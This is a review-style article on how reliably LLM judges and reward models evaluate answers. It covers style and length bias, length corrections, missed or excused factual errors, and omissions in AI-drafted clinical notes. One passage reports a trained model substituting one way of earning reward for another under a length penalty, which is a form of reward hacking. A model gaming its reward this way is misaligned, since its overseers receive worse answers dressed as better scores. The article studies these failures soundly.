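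Part of the gap comes from ties. People called 21% of the comparisons a tie, but the judges almost never did, although their instructions allowed it. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict 49.3% of the time, or roughly 62% of the time when people had a preference, which is poor but better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The rest appears to be a preference for the style of an AI assistant. GPT-5.1's conversations won 100% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, 96% with Gemini 3 Flash and 86% with Llama 3.3. When people judged, they won 44%, or about 56% if we leave out a typical share of ties. Favouritism towards a judge's own family can't explain all of this, because the Gemini and Llama judges also ranked GPT-5.1 above models from their own families. When the researchers put a single assistant-style speaker into a conversation, the judges consistently preferred that version.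 They even preferred GPT-style conversations whose lines were in random order. Content still mattered to some extent, as *Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, reports that the judges could detect extreme topic drift.

This result may not hold for all dialogue. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) had an AI judge rate 360 conversations between a user and a coding agent on a three-point scale. The judge's agreement with people was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The statistic gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Samanta and colleagues, but the difference is large. This may be because people expect an assistant's style from a coding agent but not in a chat among friends.

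### When length and style deserve their weight

Readers have good reasons to value clear formatting, and the human preference for lists in the rewritten pairs supports this. Longer answers often contain more of what readers need, and the results of correcting for length too aggressively support that.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested one such correction, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. They applied it to the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how styled the right and wrong answers are. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the right answer was plainer than the wrong one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the right answer was more styled. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

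Length-controlled scoring is a gentler approach, which benchmarks use to compare models. It fits the judge's verdicts with a formula that includes the difference in length, and then calculates what the verdicts would have been if both responses had been equally long. In a simplified form,

$$\Pr(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(q + \gamma d),$$

where $d$ is how much longer A is, $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length and $q$ is the preference that remains. The controlled score sets $d$ to zero. Style-controlled scoring adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

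Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons, so that $q + \gamma d = 0.85$, and the formula attributes 0.6 of this to length. Its controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.25)$, or 56%. But if half of the length effect came from useful content in the longer answers, the fair figure would be $\sigma(0.55)$, or 63%. The formula penalises a model for being thorough because it has no measure of content to separate from length. It also doesn't correct for flattery or vagueness, which are harder to count than words or headings.

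A correction can also reduce length bias on average but fail when an evaluator compares answers to the same prompt, which is what it has to do in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the same curve-fitting method on five reward models. Over a whole set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

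Penalising length can also make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for each token, and its average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left both at their original levels. The researchers attribute this to the model replacing one way of earning reward with another. However, the rise in confidence is small, and the pressure to be brief may have reduced accuracy more directly.

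### Two less blunt corrections

Shinoda and colleagues propose a more selective method, CIRM. It finds the reward-model neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five surface features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. It then holds those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values so that they can't respond to differences between two answers. This changed overall accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by less than one point.

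The gains were larger after training. A Llama 3 8B model trained on the preferences of a 2-billion-parameter reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and CIRM raised this to 41.9%. Preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave 40.6%. A plain length penalty did better on this measure, at 44.5%, but it cut the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, while CIRM raised it to 50.1%. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in every comparison, so its stylistic biases may have affected the results. It is also unclear why CIRM works, because with FsfairX it improved the trained model even though the reward model chose the longer answer as often as before.

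*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its stated confidence afterwards, using pairs that people have labelled. If a judge is 80% confident in the longer answer in some group of comparisons, but people choose that answer only 60% of the time, the method lowers the confidence towards 60%. It searches for such groups automatically. On five datasets, it reduced the error associated with length by a median of about 60%, and the error associated with the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. When the method was also given which answer was longer, the remaining length error fell by about another third.

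This method partly answers the objection about legitimate preferences. Length-controlled scoring removes the effect of length, while this method moves it towards the level found in human choices, so longer answers keep their advantage where people prefer them. But the correction depends on the quality of those choices and will reproduce any preference for flattery in them.

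## How much does a factual error cost a response?

A factual error has little effect on a response's score if the evaluator misses it, or notices it but takes off only a point or two. Studies of judges from 2023 and 2024 found both failures, often alongside heavy penalties for tone, grammar or brevity. Judges from 2026 do better, but mostly on tasks where the prompt contains the correct answer or a very specific question.

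### One wrong fact and a sarcastic tone

*Style Outweighs Substance* reports the starkest figures. It used Arena-Hard Auto and, as in the later regression study by Feuer and colleagues, had the judge assess five criteria before giving its overall verdict. The prompt let the judge decide how much each criterion counted.

In one study, four judges scored a set of models, most of them versions of Llama 3 8B, on each criterion and overall. Averaged over the judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

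In a second experiment, the researchers altered all of the best-scoring model's answers in the same way. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers to be bland, concise or sarcastic, with instructions to keep the factual claims. The researchers added the errors by hand, changing one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
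| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The paper concludes that judges punish unconventional style severely and are "fairly lenient on major factual errors". The numbers don't fully support this, because the factual and stylistic changes differ greatly in size. In the published sample, the user asks how to build a chatbot that answers questions from data files. The wrong version changes one bullet point, in an answer of several hundred words, to recommend formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version has a jeer at the user in almost every line. A fairer test would compare one wrong fact with one sarcastic sentence, or errors throughout with sarcasm throughout.

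There were also reasons to penalise the other changes. The judge's prompt specified a conversational and friendly tone, so marking down sarcasm was following instructions. The shortened answers had lost content because GPT-4o mini was instructed to cut helpful tips and comments in code, so some of the 63% is a penalty for incompleteness.

The correlations are even weaker evidence, because they compare whole models. If every model got one answer in five wrong and the judge rejected every wrong answer, correctness would decide many comparisons but explain none of the differences between the models' overall scores. This may partly explain why safety had a fairly low correlation, since most models had nearly identical safety scores.

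The criteria also overlap. The researchers analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgments and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, which they called quality. A halo effect could therefore produce a correlation of 0.999 for style even if style didn't cause the verdict. The correctness score is also only the judge's opinion, so it doesn't reflect errors that the judge missed.

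### Checking judges' scores against known answers

To get around the last problem, the same researchers built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Every question has a known answer, so no judge is needed. They used it to test three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

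| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard score, before and after | World knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The judge's score rose each time while world knowledge fell slightly, so a model can score much higher with a judge without gaining knowledge. This doesn't show that the judge ignored errors, because the trained models may have improved in other ways that matter. The Magpie model, for instance, gained five points on safety.

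People's votes don't track knowledge perfectly either. Across eight leading models, human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. The correlation for Arena-Hard's judge was 0.40. Both numbers are imprecise with so few models, but they suggest that people also tend to reward qualities other than knowledge, though less than the judge does.

### Minor and major errors

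A serious error should lower a response's rating more than a minor one, and Wu and Aji tested this in 2023. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions, and edited by hand any that didn't follow instructions. Some versions contained minor errors, typically invented names or wrong numbers. Others contained major errors, including bad advice such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. There were also fully accurate versions with the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner.

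The judges compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated version should win 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 points means 91%.

| Version (about 100 words unless stated) | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| One minor error | 1415 | 1265 | 1137 | 1074 |
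| Several minor errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Several major errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |

GPT-4 penalized several major errors much more than one minor error. By its ratings, the correct version should beat the version with one minor error only 60% of the time, but the version with several major errors 97% of the time.

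AI evaluators seem to penalize factual errors too little relative to other flaws. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both rated accurate answers with poor grammar below answers with several major errors, while the experts rated the accurate answers more than 200 points higher. GPT-4 also preferred a longer answer with about three minor errors to a short correct one, while the experts rated the two about equally. Part of GPT-4's preference for length may come from the prompt, which listed level of detail among the criteria.

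The experts are an imperfect standard. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the topics, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The crowd workers barely distinguished between the versions, and rated answers with major errors above a short correct one. Preference data from people like them would teach a reward model very little about accuracy.

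### Planted errors without a reference answer

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, planting a single type of flaw in each of nearly 1,900 answers. Graduate students checked that every flaw deserved a lower score. When GPT-4 Turbo scored answers one at a time and explained each score, it failed to lower the score for 54% of the factual flaws. It missed wrong numbers more often (59%) than statements turned into their opposites (46%).

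On reasoning problems, the same judge missed 23% of calculation errors, but it missed 44% of wrong final answers when the working was correct. The correct working apparently made the wrong answer look credible, even though the final answer is the part many users would copy.

Even when GPT-4 Turbo saw the original beside the flawed version, it failed to prefer the original in 42% to 63% of the factual pairs, depending on the prompt.

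To measure false alarms, the researchers also made 516 harmless changes, mostly paraphrases, that should not have affected the score.

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | Score changed after a factual flaw | Score changed after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score with explanation | 46% | 29% |
| Score with explanation and rubric | 27% | 4% |

With the simpler prompt, a changed score was weak evidence of an error, since harmless edits often changed the score too. With the rubric, the evaluator caught fewer errors, but a lower score was a much more reliable sign of one. The rubric's three-point scale left little room to mark down a single mistake, and extending it to five points helped slightly.

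All of this evidence comes from a 2024 judge, and stronger models know more facts. However, a judge that cannot answer a question itself will still struggle to recognise a wrong answer to it. The 2026 judges that Kumar and colleagues tested had this problem when they were not given the source.

### Adding the correct answer

GPT-4 Turbo did much better when Doddapaneni and colleagues put the original answer in the prompt as a reference, giving full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual flaws. This can't be compared directly with the 54% above, because an answer can lose a mark for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and only 63% of the harmless rewrites got full marks. Llama 3 70B marked down nearly everything that differed from the reference, giving full marks to 1% of the factually flawed answers and just 13% of the harmless rewrites.

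The best recent result also relies on reference answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models as judges on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Each judge received the question, an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the average accuracy was 96.5% and the lowest was 92.7%.

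A judge given the verified answer mostly has to decide whether two answers match. That would explain why reducing the judges' reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy, even on such hard questions. The result is little evidence of how well these judges would find errors unaided, and no evidence of how they weigh accuracy against style, because they judged only accuracy.

The 96.5% may be slightly too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the combinations agreed, and their shared verdict became the official label. If almost every judge accepted the same wrong answer, that mistake would count as a success.

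Judges with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. With the minimal prompt, about 17 of those would be wrong answers it accepted and about 4 would be right answers it rejected. With the long prompt, the split would be about 11 and 10.

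The choice of model mattered more. On the 124 answers where almost all the combinations agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while three OpenAI models erred only by rejecting correct ones. Gemini may have favoured answers from a related model, but the study had no answers from other model families to test this. The difference matters when choosing a judge for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model being trained for giving it.

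### Asking about one thing at a time

Judges can also do better when asked narrower questions. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and reported that its judgments improved markedly, especially on accuracy. The same change did not significantly help crowd workers.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows how much the wording of the question can matter. In the study, 20 language models explained why a rule-based system had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to bar them. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again.

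Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the stated reasons were true, on whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and on overall quality. A program that applied the rules determined which explanations would work. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that works above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counted as half. A judge who rated at random would score about 0.5.

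| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: true reasons | AUROC: would it work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges rated nearly every explanation highly for truth, and most of the explanations did name a real reason for the denial. But the ratings hardly distinguished explanations that named a rule behind the denial from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. Even accurate ratings of truth would be a poor guide to whether the advice works, because a reason can be true without being the only one.

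When asked about the outcome, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma became very good at spotting bad advice. Qwen improved much less, so a better question is not enough if the judge can't work out the answer.

Asking GPT-6 Luna first whether the advice would work apparently also improved its ratings of overall quality. When Arunkumar repeated part of the test with a separate call for each question, the model's AUROC stayed at 0.97 on the outcome but fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on overall quality. Someone who wants a single overall score may therefore get a better one by asking about the most important flaw first.

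Rule-based decisions are unusually easy to judge because the outcome follows exactly from the rules. Judges of medical or historical answers have no such procedure.

### Errors that judges miss and errors they excuse

Reference answers and narrow questions mainly help a judge find errors. They can't be relied on to make it take off enough points.

Unaided judges seem not to notice most of the errors they fail to penalize. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the cases where a judge had given the flawed and original answers the same score, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo search the judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. It found mentions of only a minority of the planted errors. This evidence is imperfect, because an explanation may omit an error the judge detected, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have overlooked some mentions.

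AI evaluators sometimes mention an error in their explanation but still penalize it too little. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one, even though it pointed out errors in its justification.

A Polish legal exam provides an extreme example of both failures, even though the AI judge had a rubric and the official answers in its prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment in a fictional case. The official examiners and GPT-4o, the AI judge, each marked the results.

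| Author of the judgment | Examiners' total (out of 100) | GPT-4o's total | Examiners' mark for legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 11B | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three, but the examiners failed them and said the errors were disqualifying.

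GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 to a judgment by Bielik, a Polish model, that relied on Article 107(3) of the procurement law. According to the official answers, the deciding provision was Article 107(2), under which the buyer should have asked the bidder to correct its documents. In its comments, GPT-4o identified the error but called it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points, which badly understated the error's importance.

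The examiners found that the judgment Claude wrote cited articles that do not exist, but GPT-4o missed this and described the provisions as "correctly referenced". The official answers listed the articles that apply, so a grader would have needed the full text of the law to establish that another article was invented.

This small study used three texts and one AI judge from 2024. The examiners knew that language models had written the judgments, though they denied that this affected their marks. GPT-4o also gave high marks for almost everything, so its marks may reflect a general tendency to score high as much as a specific disregard for legal accuracy.

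Newer judges can still excuse errors they have found, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the student's trigonometry mistake even though it had a rubric and a reference solution. On questions with one short answer, a reference nearly solves the problem, because an answer that doesn't match it is wrong. When a long answer is partly right, somebody still has to decide how many points to deduct for each error, and a judge deciding this alone may deduct far fewer than an expert would.

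## Do AI evaluators notice what is missing?

AI evaluators miss most omissions when they read a response and give a verdict. They do better if they first list what the response should contain and check each item, but even then they miss more than half. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of such notes, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

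### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge can find these omissions when it reads both the note and a transcript of the consultation. The test required notes with nothing missing. Public datasets pair transcripts with notes by clinicians, but all 98 notes that the researchers audited had important discrepancies with their transcripts, averaging 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other.

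The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. A language model that had not seen the note listed the facts in each transcript, three more model calls audited the list, and the researchers used it to correct the note. To check the extraction, they ran it on consultations with human-written fact lists, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts. They then made 500 flawed copies of the corrected notes with one change in each, removing a fact in 298 and adding or altering one in 202. The main results use 495 of these copies.

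The eight judge designs cover every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also that nothing important is missing, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times with the answers averaged. All eight use the same GPT-family model. The middle columns show paired discrimination between flawed notes and their clean counterparts, where 0.5 is chance.

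| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered fact | Paired: omission | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
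| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first four designs had no instruction to look for missing facts, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising. But the four designs with that instruction scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts.

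None of the designs was useful on single notes. The two that flagged over 40% of notes with an omission also flagged about a third of the notes without one. When false alarms were limited to 10%, none of the designs that give scores caught more than 8.3% of the omissions. The best design did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (0.683) than when it was peripheral (0.568).

The two halves of the test are not perfectly matched, because all the added and altered facts came from an earlier version of the benchmark and may have been unusually easy to spot. However, the best design also scored 0.827 on a separate set of clinical errors that physicians had labelled, without any transcript to check them against. Easy planted errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

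### Why an omission gives the judge nothing to check

If a note contains a wrong dose, the judge can compare that dose with the transcript. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the judge has to think of each fact that belongs in the note and look for it. If the judge only checks the sentences in an accurate but incomplete note, it will find support for all of them and have no reason to lower the score.

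Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, make this argument formally for a reviewer who checks an answer key. Suppose the reviewer can ask an infallible oracle whether any particular answer is correct. Let $\hat{S}$ be the answers on the key, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two possible sets of correct answers, with

$$S_1 \cap \hat{S} = S_2 \cap \hat{S}, \qquad S_1 \setminus \hat{S} \neq S_2 \setminus \hat{S}.$$

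The two sets differ only in what the key leaves out, so asking the oracle about entries on the key gives the same replies for both and can't show whether the key is complete. For example, if a key lists the prime numbers below 10 as 2, 3 and 5, the oracle will confirm all three, and the reviewer will find the gap only by thinking of 7.

This argument applies equally to people. It shows only that a reviewer can't rule out omissions by checking what is there, and a reviewer might still notice them. The judges of clinical notes had an easier task than this reviewer because the transcript contained the missing fact.

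Chen and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. They took lists of words with a given meaning, either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, and gave the lists to the models. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

The newer GPT-5.1 seemed much better at finding omissions, but most of this apparent skill could come from proposing additions freely. In an easier version of the test, it saw all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It restored 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete. The difference is 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1 to +20), compared with 30 points for wrong words. Subtracting the false alarms probably understates GPT-5.1's skill, since restoring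 the right word takes more than a willingness to add something.

The same gap appears in an even simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%, on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead, all three models scored about 99.5%. Part of that difference may arise because lines from Harry Potter stand out in a poem.

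Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out relevant parts of its input. Attention matches against text that is present, and a deleted line leaves no text to match. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. That fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where every gap is, which would make the task easier for any reader.

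These scores are from early 2025, and an ordinary program can compare two documents line by line. Wizwand's leaderboard *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* has a May 2026 entry for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet pipeline that apparently uses code for the comparison. The pipeline scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 44.7% on code changes. Matching lines wouldn't work on clinical notes, because they paraphrase the transcript.

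### Changes that mostly moved the threshold

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve the judges without changing the basic task, three of which appear in the table of designs. Telling a yes/no judge to check for completeness raised the false alarm rate almost as much as the detection rate. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates. Asking eight times had little effect on either.

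Rewording the prompt helped slightly. The researchers' company uses a judge whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, while the share of clean notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%. No other wording change improved detection without a measured drawback.

The researchers also tried GEPA, which uses a language model to rewrite a judge's prompt based on the judge's mistakes and keeps the rewrites that score better. They applied it to the best of the eight designs and tested the winning prompt on 47 consultations not used in the optimisation. Paired discrimination on omissions rose by only 0.004, well within the noise.

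All of these judges had to answer without a reasoning stage. When the researchers allowed a high level of reasoning, the plain completeness judge improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions in the held-out notes. A judge using a prompt written by hand to find omissions barely improved. Detection of added and altered facts also rose, so reasoning did not close the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions.

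Reasoning may help because it lets a model go through the candidates one at a time. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write out every word that fitted a rule, it scored 0.673 without reasoning and 0.976 with it. Reasoning helped less reliably when the models wrote tests for computer programs, where no simple rule applies. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.650 to 0.864, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

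### List the facts, then check each one

The remedy that worked best replaces the open question with many specific ones. An invented example shows how. A patient phones about a cut on her hand that has been red and swollen for two days. She has no fever, and she mentions that penicillin once made her face swell. The doctor prescribes clarithromycin for seven days and tells her to go to hospital if red streaks spread up her arm. The AI scribe writes:

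*Infected cut on hand, red and swollen for two days. No fever. Clarithromycin for seven days. To attend hospital if red streaks spread up the arm.*

Every sentence in the note is true, so a judge looking for unsupported statements would pass it. In the list-then-check method, a model first reads only the transcript, lists its facts and grades how serious omitting each one would be. It then checks whether each fact appears in the note.

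| Fact from the transcript | Importance | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Infected cut on hand, red and swollen for two days | Supporting | Yes |
| No fever | Supporting | Yes |
| Penicillin once made her face swell | Critical | **No** |
| Clarithromycin for seven days | Critical | Yes |
| Hospital if red streaks spread up the arm | Critical | Yes |

The method flags the note if any critical fact is absent, so it flags this one and names the penicillin reaction as the reason.

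Fox and colleagues built this as a pipeline of separate model calls, but they also found a version that needs only one. An early GEPA search had produced a prompt with the instruction to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt did poorly at first but improved once the judge had enough room to reason through those steps. They ran it three times per note and flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

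| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

When false alarms are held to a tolerable rate, both versions do far better than the eight original designs but still miss most omissions. The pipeline is also poor at detecting added or altered facts (0.661), because a false statement doesn't make any true fact disappear. It needs another judge to check accuracy. The single prompt detects these errors well (0.978).

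Giving the judge the list provides only part of the benefit. On the held-out notes, the plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts catches few omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the result. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same low false-alarm rate, averaging caught 7.6% of the held-out omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%. Flagging absent supporting facts too would catch 59.0% of omissions in the full set, but it would also flag 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave out minor details.

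### A fact that survives elsewhere in the note

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from one place but still appears in another. Suppose the note about the infected cut listed penicillin under "Allergies", and the treatment plan read "clarithromycin because of penicillin allergy". If the entry under "Allergies" is removed, the check still finds the allergy in the plan and passes the note. A doctor who looks only under "Allergies" before prescribing would miss it.

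In 57 of the 293 omissions, a full restatement of the fact survived elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate. When the researchers looked at where the facts survived, 55 of 61 were under a different heading from the original, which weakens the objection that a note still containing the fact is not really incomplete. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they have not tested this.

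### How far the clinical results generalise

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. The physician who checked the benchmark is also a co-author. They released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the judgments, so others can check the results.

The pipeline also resembles the procedure that produced the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. To test for this, the researchers wrote a cruder fact-checking judge with different prompts and had a different model extract the facts. This judge scored 0.801 on held-out omissions, about the same as the pipeline, so listing facts probably helps in its own right.

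The gap between errors and omissions appears to be more general than the finding that judges are useless on single notes. When the researchers ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, the designs scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered facts and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. But the better design caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%, which none of the GPT designs managed. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

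The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. On 261 notes from three commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on notes with no confirmed problem may be correct, because real notes leave out more than the corrected ones and the reviewers who cleared them could have missed something. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed problem.

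### When there is no source to compare with

A transcript shows what a clinical note should contain, but most questions to a chatbot come with no such reference, so the evaluator has to work out what a complete answer would include. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* on answers to patients' medical questions, using three judges (GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a medical model) and several prompts.

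The judges barely distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones. On answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On answers from HealthBench, excluding a circular comparison, it was between 0.50 and 0.66, but the completeness labels there came partly from GPT-4.1, which had graded the answers against clinicians' criteria. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians who used these judges to select answers for review would still have to read at least 90% of all answers.

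Checklists didn't help here. When a language model wrote a checklist for each question and the judge went through it, AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51 on the clinician-marked answers. Checking an answer against a list of facts therefore seems to depend on having a source for the list. A model that doesn't think of a risk when judging an answer may not think of it when writing the checklist either.

Even when judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often identified different omissions. They named the same omission in 24.6% of these cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%, though these percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini made the comparisons. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge identified a missing list of symptoms and conditions that would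 make exercise unsafe. A system that revised the answer to address the judge's criticism would not add the clinician's warning.

Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps helped the judges notice omissions, but not assess how much they mattered. With the simplest rubric, the judges showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77.0% of the incomplete answers they passed. With the new prompt, this fell to 49.9%, but the share in which they noticed the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27.3 points.

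### Do people notice omissions?

People also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors and omissions in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked primary care doctors to review the drafts. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of each. According to a summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

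This pattern comes from one study of a different task. If it is general, the gap between errors and omissions is specific to AI judges, but *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for human reviewers too. Other studies that Fox and colleagues collected report human detection rates as high as 92%, mostly on easier tasks.

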